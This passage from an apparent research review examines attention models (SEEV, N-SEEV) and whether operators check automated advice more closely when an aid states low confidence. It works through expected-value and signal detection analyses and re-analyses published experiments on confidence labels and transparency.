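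The researchers tried to predict the share of time each student spent looking at each dial, early and late in practice, from the dial's bandwidth and points. Adding the two predictors fitted better than multiplying them in all six comparisons, even after the researchers corrected for the additive model's greater freedom to fit the data, which comes from having two separate terms instead of one. Five of the six additive models accounted for a significant part of the variance, compared with three of the six multiplicative ones.

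The result is tentative because the students were in three groups of only five and the researchers had collected half of their planned data. The researchers also made sure that every dial produced some alarms, so the experiment could not show what people do when an important display never has anything new on it, which is where the two formulas differ most.

Movement and alarms were correlated in Senders's experiments. To help show which of them people follow, Byrne and Kirlik varied the correlation between a dial's bandwidth and its number of alarms. It was about 1 for one group of students, 0.75 for another and 0.25 for the third.

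When movement was a perfect guide to alarms, it influenced where students looked from the start, and its influence seemed to grow with practice. In the 0.25 group, movement had a small influence at first and no detectable influence by the end, when the points had begun to affect their gaze instead. This is hard to explain if movement simply attracts the eyes. The Delft students, who did look at irrelevant movement, had only a few minutes with the dials, while these students had several hours to learn which movement to ignore.

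In the 0.75 group, the number of points a dial was worth had no detectable effect on looking, early or late. Byrne and Kirlik speculate that a cue that is right most of the time is harder to deal with than one that people recognise as nearly useless and ignore. The group had only five students, so the finding may be due to chance, and movement on a dial is not the same as advice from an aid. Still, the finding suggests that partly reliable information can distract people from what matters.

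### From shares of looking to noticing a change

Wickens and colleagues extended the model to predict noticing, such as whether a pilot will see a particular warning light in time, which a designer cannot tell from how people divide their time. They named the result N-SEEV. It uses the four terms to set the probability that the eyes will go to each area next, then samples from those probabilities. According to *N-SEEV* (Steelman-Allen, McCarley and colleagues, 2009), the model predicts the share of attention each area gets, the likelihood of a move between any two areas, and the number of eye movements before someone looks at a new event.

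In a simplified version of the drone example, suppose each eye movement has a 4% chance of landing on the battery gauge. The chance that the operator has still not looked at it after n eye movements is 0.96ⁿ, which is 44% after 20 movements. If a flashing light raises the chance of landing on the gauge to 50% per movement, the chance that the operator has still not looked is only 3% after five movements. In the actual model, the odds also depend on where the eyes are, because that affects the effort of looking at the gauge.

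Steelman, McCarley and Wickens published the fullest version of the computational model in 2011, in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces*. They noted that recommended practices for designing warnings concentrate on making alerts salient. However, how easily a person notices an alert also depends on what they are doing and what else is on the display, so they may still miss a salient one.

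Steelman-Allen's dissertation compared the model with looking times from a realistic flight simulator, misses and response times from an earlier alert experiment, and data from two new experiments. In the new experiments, people steered along a route on a central display while watching for alerts away from the centre. Steelman-Allen varied the alerts' salience, frequency and distance from the centre, as well as the difficulty of steering. Based on the results, Steelman-Allen recommends putting critical alerts that people rarely expect close to the central display, but away from anything else that moves.

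Wickens, Sebok and colleagues also tested the extension in a simpler simulation than the 747 cockpit, where pilots had to notice changes in flight mode annunciators, small indicators that show what the autopilot is doing. Across conditions, the model's predictions of how quickly and accurately pilots noticed them correlated above 0.95 with the results.

A harder test came from events that pilots had little reason to expect. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, pooled 25 simulator studies in which something went wrong, such as another aircraft appearing on the runway. Pilots missed 48% of the first failures in an experiment ("black swans") and 29% of later failures ("grey swans"), which they had more reason to expect.

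The researchers then set the model's ratings to match six conditions from these studies. The model predicted the miss rate in each to within 14%, and in four of them to within 7%. The predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.73, which is much weaker than the correlations for everyday looking and is based on only six conditions. But the researchers had developed the model on other data, so this was a real prediction of how often pilots miss a dangerous event.

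In the pooled data, expectancy had the effect the model predicts only for events outside the window. Pilots missed 50% of first failures there but 23% of later ones. For events on the cockpit displays, they missed 41% in both cases. Part of the difference may come from the choice of studies. Many of those with a first failure outside the window also had a display showing the route as a highway in the sky, which drew pilots' eyes down into the cockpit.

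### Average shares and single looks

Byrne and Kirlik object that SEEV, in its original form, does not model how people decide where to look. It predicts the share of time they spend looking at each place over several minutes, and very different habits can produce the same share. One drone operator may look at the battery gauge for one second in every 25, while another looks for four seconds in every 100. Both give the gauge 4% of their time, but the second leaves it unwatched for 96 seconds at a stretch. With a decision aid, the order also matters, because looking at the map after accepting a recommendation does not count as checking the recommendation.

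Byrne and Kirlik built their own model in ACT-R, a general-purpose program for simulating human perception, thought and action step by step. The model simulates a pilot landing at Santa Barbara airport. They compared its behavior with the eye movements of three real pilots. The model matched much of the variation in how often the pilots moved their eyes from one display to another, and the broad pattern of where they looked.

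They did not conclude that SEEV was wrong. In their view, it describes which features of a task ought to affect where people look, and how, and any step-by-step simulation should produce results that fit it. N-SEEV narrows the gap between the two kinds of model because it predicts moves between areas as well as totals.

SEEV can also take a person's uncertainty into account. *A Closed-Loop Model of Operator Visual Attention* applies it to a simulated lunar landing in which control passes from the autopilot to the astronaut. The simulated astronaut keeps an estimate of each reading and chooses where to look partly by how uncertain each estimate has become, much as Senders proposed in his later formulas. On average, the model's predictions of each instrument's share of attention were within 3.6% of people's actual shares in the experiment.

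### Looking is not understanding

Mumaw and colleagues, writing for NASA, accept that SEEV predicts eye movements fairly well, but object that monitoring an aircraft is mostly about making sense of the situation, and scanning the instruments is only part of that. A pilot has a mental picture of what the aircraft is doing and what should happen next. When something is missing from the picture or doesn't fit, the pilot looks for information to resolve the problem, and compares each reading with the value it should have.

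One of their cases involves an airliner at 31,000 feet that has to pass a certain point at or below 16,000 feet. Air traffic control delays the descent. The pilot uses a rule of thumb, three nautical miles for every 1,000 feet of descent, to work out that the aircraft must start down at least 45 miles before the point. From then on, the pilot watches the navigation display to see how close the aircraft is to that place. The display has become valuable because it shows something specific that the pilot now needs to know.

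SEEV could represent this by giving the navigation display a higher value during the delay. In the version by Gore and colleagues, value depends on which tasks are active, so it can change during a flight. But a modeller would need to know that the pilot had this question. Mumaw and colleagues consider value the most important of the four terms, and complain that mathematical models offer little explanation of where it comes from.

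Studies of where pilots look support part of their argument. Mumaw and colleagues found that, within the same study, one pilot sometimes gave a display at least twice the share of time that another did. Looking at an instrument more also did not always go with better flying. Lefrancois and colleagues (2016) had 20 pilots fly an approach by hand, and the four who flew it best spent more time than the rest looking at the aircraft's attitude. Reynal and colleagues (2017) gave ten pilots an automated approach that they should have abandoned. The five who wrongly continued to land had spent more time looking at attitude than the five who abandoned the approach.

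The results do not contradict each other, because the two tasks were different and the groups were small. But they mean that nobody can judge how well a pilot is monitoring from looking time alone. The life-support experiment showed the same for decision aids. A model of where people look can predict whether they are likely to see the evidence against a piece of advice, but not whether they will recognise it as evidence.

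### When an aid reads the data first

The terms of the model can also represent an operator's trust in an aid. Suppose the drone has an aid that searches the camera images for obstacles and marks them on the map. Avoiding obstacles still has a value of 0.7, since a collision would be as serious as before. An operator who trusts the aid can get the same information from the map, so the camera view's relevance to obstacles falls from high to low and the map's rises from low to high. The operator also rarely expects to see an obstacle that the aid has not marked, so expectancy for the camera view drops from high to low.

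With these ratings, the camera view's share of looking time falls from 50% to 23% under addition, and from 69% to 14% under multiplication. An operator who trusts the aid more has less reason to look at the raw data. If the operator believes that the aid never makes mistakes, expectancy for the camera view becomes zero. The multiplicative formula then predicts that the operator will stop looking at the camera view, while the additive formula still predicts 13% of looking time there because the view remains relevant to the tasks.

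The prediction depends on what expectancy means. The camera picture moves just as much with the aid as without it, so a modeller who based expectancy on bandwidth, as usual, would still rate it high. For SEEV to apply to checking, expectancy has to mean how often the operator expects the raw data to contradict the aid. The results from Byrne and Kirlik's 0.25 group suggest that people can learn to ignore uninformative movement, but those students saw an alarm about every four seconds. An operator whose aid makes one mistake in a hundred cases has far less experience to learn from about how often it is wrong.

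Expectancy also depends on the operator's beliefs, which may be out of date. The first mistake by an aid that has always been right is unexpected, so the operator will probably be looking elsewhere when it happens. An aid that states its confidence gives the operator a reason to adjust expectancy for each recommendation without waiting for a mistake.

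## From stated confidence to checking: deriving the predictions

SEEV can represent an operator who expects more mistakes after a low-confidence label, but its ratings don't show how likely a mistake must be before a check is worth the effort. Tatasciore and colleagues make a qualitative prediction that operators will examine the task information more closely after a low-confidence label than after a high-confidence one.

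In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had already applied this idea to reliability, taking into account the effort of getting the information. They noted that operators may check an aid with a poor record too much and end up rejecting correct advice.

The calculation below illustrates the argument with invented figures. It doesn't come from either paper, though researchers have used similar reasoning before. For example, *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, an expected-value analysis, weighs the probabilities and harms of misses and false alarms to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures.

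### When a perfect check pays

An operator has to choose between Plan A, which the aid recommends, and Plan B. The advice is right with probability p, and a wrong choice costs L units. Checking costs c units of time and effort and always reveals the right plan. (Here c is the cost of checking, not response bias.)

Without checking, the operator should accept the advice if p is above 0.5 and reject it if p is below 0.5. Accepting goes wrong with probability 1 − p and rejecting goes wrong with probability p, so the better choice has an expected loss of L × min(p, 1 − p), where "min" means the smaller of the two. A perfect check removes that loss, so it pays when

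L × min(p, 1 − p) > c

The table uses L = 10 and c = 2.

| Probability that the advice is right | Best choice without a check | Expected loss without a check | Net gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Accept | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.60 | Accept | 4.0 | +2.0 |
| 0.25 | Reject | 2.5 | +0.5 |

At 90%, the operator would give up 2 units to avoid an average loss of 1. At 60%, the same check avoids an average loss of 4. Checking breaks even at 80% and 20%.

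These points depend on the cost of checking. If a check costs 0.5 units, it is worthwhile at any confidence between 5% and 95%, so the operator should check both the 90% and the 60% advice. If it costs more than 5 units, it is never worthwhile. An experiment could therefore find that people check high-confidence and low-confidence advice equally often because the cost of checking was too low or too high, even if they followed the theory exactly.

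A confidence label can also make a sensible operator less accurate. Suppose the aid is right in 75% of cases and gives no labels. A check is worth 2.5 units and takes 2, so the operator should check all 100 cases, which takes 200 units, and will get every one right. Now suppose the aid labels half of its advice as 90% likely to be right and the other half as 60%, as in the vehicle task. The operator should check only the low-confidence half, which takes 100 units, and will accept five wrong recommendations in the other half, which lose another 50. The total loss falls from 200 units to 150, but the number of mistakes rises from zero to five.

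Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, reach a different result for an ideal decision maker who faces only two possible states of the world. Advice may lead this decision maker to gather less information, but it never lowers the average quality of their decisions. The results differ because this decision maker can gather any amount of information, at a cost that depends on how much uncertainty it removes, whereas the operator above makes a complete check at a fixed cost.

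Their guarantee fails when there are three possible states. In their example, a treatment may help a patient slightly, help a great deal, or do harm. Advice can be decisive enough to stop the doctor from running tests that would have improved the decision.

### Why very low confidence favours rejection

In the two-plan illustration, checking is most valuable at p = 0.5, where the operator has no idea which plan is right. Its value falls again below 0.5 because the operator can do the opposite of what the advice recommends. Advice that is right 10% of the time is therefore as useful as advice that is right 90% of the time.

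The prediction that lower confidence leads to closer checking therefore holds only down to about 50% confidence. The vehicle task's "somewhat confident" label, at 60%, is close to the point where checking is worth most. For the pilots in the icing study, whose low-confidence advice was right 25% of the time, a perfect check would barely be worth making with the figures in the table. If checking subtracted 3 units instead of 2, the pilots' policy of always rejecting low-confidence advice would be best.

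Doctors face a similar choice. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a threshold model that Pauker and colleagues published in 1980. A doctor rules out a disease if it is unlikely enough, starts treatment if it is likely enough, and investigates further in between.

The fall in value below 50% depends on having an obvious alternative. An operator who knows that Plan A is wrong can choose Plan B, but a worker who knows that a draft is wrong still has to find the mistake. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker checking AI-written drafts, and checking in that model keeps increasing as errors become more likely. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) likewise proposes that people check more as an assistant seems less reliable, and that they check less when checking takes more effort.

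Lijo's model also predicts how long a check should last. If there is an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. The best checking time is κ × ln(q/q†), where q is the probability of an error and q† is the error rate below which checking isn't worth the time. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, repairing an error takes 10 minutes, and an error the worker misses takes up 600 minutes later, so q† is about 0.85%.

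With those figures, a draft that is 90% likely to be right deserves about 12 minutes of checking, and one that is 60% likely to be right deserves about 19. The second draft is four times as likely to contain an error but deserves only about 7 more minutes. A person who follows the theory may therefore spend quite a long time checking high-confidence advice, and only modestly longer checking lower-confidence advice.

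### When the check can be wrong

Real checks miss errors and raise false alarms. Suppose a check flags 70% of wrong advice but also flags 10% of right advice.

Out of 100 recommendations with a 90% chance of being right, 10 are wrong and the check flags 7 of them. It also flags 9 of the 90 right ones. A flagged recommendation is still more likely to be right than wrong, by 9 to 7, so the operator should accept it. The check has no value because it can't change the operator's choice. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* applies the same principle to medicine, saying that a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence how doctors manage the patient.

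At 60% confidence, 40 of the 100 recommendations are wrong. The check flags 28 of them and 6 of the right ones, so the operator should reject whatever it flags. Mistakes fall from 40 to 18, made up of 12 errors the check missed and 6 right recommendations the operator rejected. This saves 2.2 units per recommendation, or 0.2 after subtracting the 2 units that checking takes.

At 25%, the check is again worth nothing. It leaves 45 recommendations unflagged, and half are wrong, so the operator does no better by accepting them than by rejecting everything.

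With a checking cost of 2 units, this check is worthwhile only when the advice is between about 42% and 63% likely to be right, compared with 20% to 80% for the perfect check. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes a similar pattern in medicine, where the range of disease probabilities in which a doctor should test, rather than treat the disease or rule it out, depends on the test's accuracy.

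Higher stakes do not necessarily make the imperfect check worthwhile. When advice is right 90% of the time, a perfect check is worthwhile once a wrong choice loses more than 20 units. The imperfect check has no value at that accuracy, however large the loss, as long as both kinds of mistake lose the same amount. If accepting wrong advice loses 20 units and rejecting right advice loses 10, the operator should act on a flag, and the check saves 0.5 units per recommendation before subtracting its cost.

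People's own judgement can be a check of this kind. The students in the vehicle task chose correctly a little over 80% of the time without the aid. If a student is equally accurate whether the aid is right or wrong, disagreeing with the aid is a good reason to reject advice given with 60% confidence, but not advice given with 90% confidence, because then the student is more likely than the aid to be wrong. Someone who looks at the map, sees a problem and still accepts high-confidence advice may therefore be acting reasonably, although a second look might show which of them is right.

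### How a label can change decisions without changing checking

A confidence label can affect people's decisions even when they check all advice equally closely. Suppose an operator inspects every recommendation with the same care and forms an impression of how good it looks. The operator then needs a criterion for how good a recommendation must look before they accept it. When the advice is 90% likely to be right, a slightly bad impression is probably misleading, so the criterion should be low. It should be higher when the advice is 60% likely to be right.

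Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used signal detection theory to analyse a person working with an automated monitor. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, considered a "contingent criterion" model, in which people move their criterion depending on the aid's judgement.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best response bias is ln((1 − p)/p) divided by d′. For an operator with a d′ of 1.5, this is −1.46 for advice that is 90% likely to be right and −0.27 for advice that is 60% likely to be right. The table compares this operator with one who checks low-confidence advice more closely, which raises d′ for that advice to 2.5.

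| Advice | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, both operators | 0.99 | 0.24 | 1.5 |
| 60%, same checking | 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| 60%, closer checking | 0.92 | 0.86 | 2.5 |

Both operators have a lower hit rate and a higher correct rejection rate on low-confidence advice. The correct rejection rate nearly triples even for the operator who doesn't check that advice more closely.

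Research on perception shows that cues can move people's decision criterion without making them look more closely. In *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal*, people judged the average tilt of 30 striped patches and saw a cue suggesting the answer either before or after the patches. A simple model in which cues moved only the criterion reproduced the results for both timings, with a larger shift when the cue came after. A cue that comes after the patches can't make people look at them more carefully, so an experiment on decision aids could use the same design by hiding the data before showing the confidence label.

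People probably move their criterion less than the table assumes. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* tested about 200 people in each of five conditions and found that they moved it in the right direction but less than was optimal. *Leaving money on the table* found a similar problem among users of diagnostic aids, who fell furthest short of the best possible performance when the aid was most reliable. The difference between the 90% and 60% rows may therefore be smaller in practice, even if confidence affects only response bias.

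### Evidence that would tell the two accounts apart

Closer checking and a shift in bias can happen together, and an ideal operator would often do both. The table shows what each would produce on its own.

| Evidence | Closer checking of low-confidence advice | Shift in bias only |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the data, or requests for it | More on low-confidence advice | Equal |
| d′ within each confidence level | Higher on low-confidence advice | Equal |
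| Gain in d′ from transparency | Larger on low-confidence advice | Equal |

Looks and requests are the most direct evidence of checking, if they come before the decision and concern data that could reveal an error. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* examines a version of the vehicle task in which people can choose whether to see transparency information, so researchers can record their requests. But people can also check more closely by reading the same display more carefully, without requesting anything extra.

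Researchers can use sensitivity to detect that kind of difference, but they have to calculate it separately for each confidence level. If they pool all the advice, the operator who checks everything equally has an overall d′ of about 1.7 instead of 1.5, because the labels help to separate right advice from wrong. The cases must also be similarly difficult at each confidence level. In the field, an aid may report low confidence because a case is hard, and d′ could then be lower for low-confidence advice even though people check it more closely. Tatasciore and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning confidence labels to missions, subject to the number of correct and incorrect recommendations required for each label.

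Another weakness of their comparison was that each block of 100 missions contained only five errors on high-confidence advice. With so few errors, the usual correction for rates of 0 and 1 strongly affects d′. A student who accepted every recommendation in a block would have a d′ of 1.0 on high-confidence advice but only 0.17 on low-confidence advice. This difference could hide an improvement in how well students checked low-confidence advice.

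The prediction about transparency follows from the value of checking. A more transparent display makes checks more accurate, and that accuracy is worth more when a check is likely to change the decision. Suppose high transparency raises the share of wrong advice that a check catches from 70% to 90%, without changing the false alarm rate. Before subtracting the time and effort of checking, the check's value rises from 2.2 to 3 units for advice given with 60% confidence and stays at zero for advice given with 90% confidence. Tatasciore and colleagues therefore expected high transparency to raise both hit rates and correct rejection rates on low-confidence missions.

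A test of this prediction has to compare gains in d′, because a larger gain in correct decisions on 60% advice would not be enough to confirm it. If transparency raised d′ from 1.5 to 2.5 at both confidence levels, the share of correct decisions would still rise by about 12 percentage points on 60% advice and only 4 on 90% advice, because there are fewer mistakes to prevent at 90%.

Transparency may also reduce the effort of checking, which could reverse the prediction. Suppose the operator has a perfect check, and a new display cuts the effort per check from 2 units to 0.5. The operator was already checking the 60% advice and now also checks the 90% advice, so all the improvement in accuracy comes from the high-confidence cases. Tatasciore and colleagues also suggested that transparency might protect people from accepting high-confidence advice too readily. Equal accuracy gains at both confidence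 levels would be weaker evidence against closer checking than a record showing that people looked at the data equally often.

Experimenters can also ask people what they found. Gegoff and colleagues had participants judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate, separately from whether they accepted its plan. If people distinguished accurate from inaccurate information better when advice came with low confidence, a greater tendency to reject the plan could not easily explain the improvement.

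### Why slower decisions are ambiguous

Slower decisions on low-confidence advice could mean that people are checking more closely, as the theory predicts, or that they are less biased toward accepting the advice. In one common kind of decision model, people accumulate evidence until they have enough to accept or reject. A low-confidence label starts them further from accepting than a high-confidence label does, so accepting takes longer even if they gather evidence at the same rate.

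The mix of answers can also change the average decision time. Suppose accepting always takes 10 seconds and rejecting always takes 14, whatever the label. The operator from the bias example, who checks everything equally, makes few correct rejections on 90% advice, so correct decisions there take 10.1 seconds on average. On 60% advice, about a third of the correct decisions are rejections, and the average rises to 11.4 seconds. Researchers who average over all correct decisions would find a 1.3-second delay even though the operator did no extra checking.

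Comparing acceptances only with acceptances, and rejections only with rejections, would remove this second problem but not the first. *Modelling decision-making biases* explains that mathematical models of cognition can separate the processes that contribute to performance. Even then, a longer decision may reflect hesitation rather than a closer look at the map, so timing is more useful alongside a record of what people looked at.

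### When the stated confidence is wrong

An inaccurate label leads operators to check the wrong cases. Suppose an overconfident aid claims to be 90% sure but is right only 60% of the time. With the perfect check and the costs above, the operator accepts the advice without checking and loses 4 units on average, 2 more than a check would have cost. If an underconfident aid claims 60% but is right 90% of the time, the operator spends 2 units on a check to avoid an average loss of 1, which wastes 1 unit.

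Lijo finds a larger imbalance in the model of checking drafts. With κ at 5 minutes, a worker who believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are loses about 33 minutes per draft, including later losses from the extra errors, if the true error rate is above roughly 8.5%. A worker who believes that errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about 7 minutes. The worker who trusts the AI too much also appears more productive, because they spend less time on each draft and the losses from missed errors come later.

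The operator can also misread an accurate label. Someone who takes 90% to mean 80%, and 60% to mean 70%, would value a perfect check at 2 and 3 units instead of 1 and 4, and so would have much less reason to treat the two labels differently. If an experiment finds little difference in checking, the participants may have followed expected value but misunderstood the labels, so it helps to ask them how often they think advice with each label is right.

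Feedback can correct such beliefs. The students in the vehicle task learned after every mission whether the Recommender had been right, but many workplaces provide no such feedback. Without it, an operator who never checks high-confidence advice may not discover that the aid is overconfident until a mistake causes visible harm. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) warns that optimistic claims about an AI agent's accuracy can lead users to check less or stop checking. It suggests that future work explore mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, regardless of the system's estimated accuracy.

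## Checking inferred from decisions: experiments with stated confidence and known reliability

Tatasciore and colleagues recorded which plan each student chose and how long the choice took, but not what the student looked at. If students checked low-confidence advice more closely than high-confidence advice, the only evidence would be in their choices and response times.

### The same aid with and without confidence labels

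Of the 131 students in the vehicle experiment, 67 saw a confidence label with each recommendation and 64 did not. Each student completed 200 missions, half with the low-transparency display and half with the high-transparency display, and rated their workload from 1 to 10 after each mission. Students could earn up to 30 Australian dollars for performing well. The table gives averages, with decision times for correct decisions only.

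| Measure | No labels | Labels, all missions | "Somewhat confident" missions | "Highly confident" missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| d′ | 1.99 | 1.98 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| c | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Decision time | 11.3 s | 11.1 s | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Workload | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

The labels had no overall benefit. The first two columns are almost identical, working out at about 85 correct choices per 100 missions for students with labels and 84 for students without them. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the aid or how usable they found it.

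The students did use the labels, though. On "somewhat confident" missions they accepted less of the correct advice, rejected more of the incorrect advice, took 1.7 seconds longer and found the work slightly harder. All four differences were statistically significant. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that the effects of the two kinds of mission, which came up equally often, roughly cancelled out in the overall averages.

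That fits the decision times, which were longer than the other group's on one kind of mission and shorter on the other. The accuracy rates differed mainly on "highly confident" missions, where the hit rate was three percentage points higher than that of students who saw no labels and the correct rejection rate was nine points lower. On "somewhat confident" missions, both rates were within about one point of those students' rates. The drop in correct rejections hardly affected the overall average, because only a fifth of the errors came with high confidence.

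The high-confidence label may therefore have made students more accepting, while the low-confidence label changed little. Expected-value theories predict both more checking than usual at 60% confidence and less at 90%. But the researchers did not test whether either kind of mission differed from the unlabelled group, so the evidence for this asymmetry is only suggestive.

### A change in bias, with no clear change in sensitivity

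If people had checked low-confidence advice more closely, d′ should have been higher for that advice. It was 1.87 for low-confidence advice and 1.80 for high-confidence advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Based on the reported test, the true difference is unlikely to be much more than 0.2, whereas closer checking raised the operator's d′ by a full point in the earlier illustration. Response bias did change, from −0.53 on high-confidence missions to −0.23 on low-confidence ones.

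These results look much more like a shift in bias than like closer checking. But the 0.2 limit isn't firm, because the correction for perfect scores strongly affects d′ for high-confidence advice.

The comparison between the two groups is a weaker test. The labels would have raised overall d′ to only about 2.09 if students who saw them had judged advice exactly as well as the other group, with a d′ of 1.99 on both kinds of mission, and had shifted their bias as they actually did. With about 65 students in each group and widely varying scores, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 0.1. A gain of a full point on low-confidence advice would have raised overall d′ to about 2.6, which would have been hard to miss.

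The students also shifted their bias less than they should have. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the formula for the best bias, at the students' levels of sensitivity, gives −0.22 for low-confidence advice and −1.22 for high-confidence advice. The students' bias was almost exactly right on low-confidence missions, but on high-confidence missions their bias towards accepting the advice was less than half as strong as it should have been.

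In 50 missions with low-confidence recommendations, a student who accepted every recommendation would have been right 30 times. The students were right about 41 times, so using their own judgement gave them about 11 more correct decisions. In 50 missions with high-confidence recommendations, accepting every one would have made them right 45 times, but using their own judgement they were right about 44 times.

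The students had clearly done some checking on the high-confidence missions, because they rejected 64% of the incorrect advice but only 9% of the correct advice. With the best bias, the same checking would have produced about 46 correct decisions, one more than accepting all the advice. The students trusted their own objections too much when the Recommender was probably right.

The students gave up little by checking for a gain of only one mission in 50, because they had no other task and used less than half of the 25 seconds available. When people give up so little by checking, expected-value theories allow them to check all the advice, and then d′ should be about the same for both labels. Tatasciore and colleagues note that graded alarms have helped people doing two tasks at once, and suggest testing confidence labels under similar conditions.

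### What the slower decisions show

In this experiment, the best sign of closer checking is the extra 1.7 seconds participants took on low-confidence missions. Some of that time may come from the larger share of rejections, if rejecting a plan takes longer than accepting one. Rejections made up about 36% of correct decisions on low-confidence missions, compared with 7% on high-confidence missions.

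The mix could explain the whole gap only if a correct rejection took about six seconds longer than a correct acceptance. That is a large difference for decisions that averaged about 11 seconds, so the students probably did slow down a little. They may have spent the extra time going back over the map or just hesitating. If they did look harder, they did not get measurably better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

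### Transparency helped equally with either label

The high-transparency display gave students more to check with. If a low-confidence label had prompted them to use it, transparency should have helped most on low-confidence missions. The next table covers only the students who saw labels. (The published table appears to have swapped two of the decision times, which match the paper's own averages only when exchanged.)

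| Label | Transparency | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | d′ | c | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | Low | 0.85 | 0.74 | 1.76 | −0.17 | 12.2 s |
| Somewhat confident | High | 0.89 | 0.75 | 1.99 | −0.29 | 11.8 s |
| Highly confident | Low | 0.89 | 0.62 | 1.60 | −0.48 | 10.8 s |
| Highly confident | High | 0.93 | 0.67 | 2.01 | −0.57 | 9.8 s |

High transparency raised d′ by 0.23 on low-confidence missions and by 0.41 on high-confidence ones. The gain was predicted to be larger on low-confidence missions, but it was smaller, and the difference was not significant. On low-confidence missions, the correct rejection rate barely changed and the hit rate rose by four points, the same increase as on high-confidence missions.

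Transparency did not change how far the labels shifted hit rates, correct rejection rates or bias either. It did slightly widen the workload gap: students found high-confidence missions easier than low-confidence ones by 0.2 points with the low-transparency display and by 0.4 points with the high-transparency one. The gap in decision times also widened, from 1.4 to 2.0 seconds, but this change was not quite significant. Students may have relaxed most when stated confidence was high and the display was more transparent, but there is no evidence from the experiment that this made them less accurate.

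Across all 131 students, the high-transparency display raised d′ from 1.81 to 2.15, shortened the average correct decision by a second and reduced workload. Almost all of the improvement in d′ came from students accepting correct advice more often. They rejected 73% of incorrect advice with high transparency and 72% with low transparency, even though the high-transparency display contained the details that would have exposed the errors.

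An increase in how much advice people accept can hide an improvement in how well they detect errors. If transparency had only made students more willing to accept advice, they would have accepted more incorrect advice as well as more correct advice. Instead, their hit rate rose while their correct rejection rate held steady, so they must have become better at telling the two apart. The improvement reduced disuse (rejecting correct advice) but not misuse (accepting incorrect advice).

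### When low confidence means a hard problem

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) found a similar result in *Transparent systems, opaque results*. They asked students to steer a simulated ship to avoid a collision. An aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and students then had eight seconds to act. After each scenario, they received a score for safety, efficiency and following the rules of navigation.

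In the second of two experiments, 56 students each completed 40 scenarios. Caskade recommended a turn in 32 of them and was right in 24. Half of the students saw its confidence as a percentage next to each recommendation. To make Caskade's errors realistic, the researchers made both its errors and its confidence depend on how hard the problem was. A problem was hard when turning left and turning right would leave similar distances between the ships.

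| Difficulty | Stated confidence | Recommended turns that were right | How often students followed the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 65–69% | 7 of 12 | 64.3% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 8 of 11 | 73.4% |
| Easy | 75–80% | 9 of 9 | 80.6% |

The last column includes students who never saw any confidence figures, so the apparent match between students' behavior and the stated confidence may not be a response to those figures. The paper does not report that the pattern differed between the groups. Overall, students with the figures followed Caskade 75.3% of the time and those without them 72.2%. The difference was not significant, and a Bayesian test favoured no difference by about three to one.

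When Caskade was wrong, students who saw its confidence followed it 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for students who did not. This difference was not significant either, and there was no sign that seeing the figures protected students from bad advice. The two groups reported similar trust in the aid and kept similar distances from the other ship.

Pharmer and colleagues had expected students to rely on the aid more when the problem was harder. They suggest that students followed it less because they had learned from their scores that it often failed on hard problems. Both groups received the same feedback, so this would explain why compliance fell whether or not students saw a confidence percentage. It would also mean that students learned little from the percentages that they could not already infer from the problem itself.

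The design makes it hard to detect an effect on checking. Low confidence always came with a difficult problem, and that difficulty could have hidden any benefit of closer checking. In the vehicle task, by contrast, Tatasciore and colleagues assigned the labels at random.

The stated figures also understated how much the aid's accuracy varied. If a wrong choice loses 10 units, as in the earlier illustration, a perfect check is worth 3.3 units at a stated confidence of 67% and 2.2 units at 78%. At Caskade's actual error rates, it would have been worth about 4.2 units on hard problems and nothing on easy ones. A student who took the percentages literally therefore had only a modest reason to treat hard and easy problems differently.

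The students also did not seem able to check very well. The averages for correct and incorrect turn advice give a d′ of only about 0.4 with confidence figures and 0.6 without them, compared with about 2 in the vehicle task. These figures are rough because they come from group averages, not each student's own scores. But students who can barely tell good advice from bad gain little from looking again, and they would have done better in this task by following every recommendation.

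In their first experiment, with 72 students, Pharmer and colleagues had more success when they instead explained beforehand that Caskade took the rules of navigation into account. Those rules favour right turns, and students followed correct advice to turn left 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier study. The explanation may not account for all of the difference, because the aid in the earlier study had not considered the rules and the participants were different people.

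### Why confidence helped the pilots

The best-known result in favour of stated confidence comes from McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. This second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

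Tatasciore and colleagues attribute the different result mainly to how often low-confidence advice was right. The icing aid was right in 89% of high-confidence cases but only 25% of low-confidence ones, so the pilots who simply rejected low-confidence advice were usually right.

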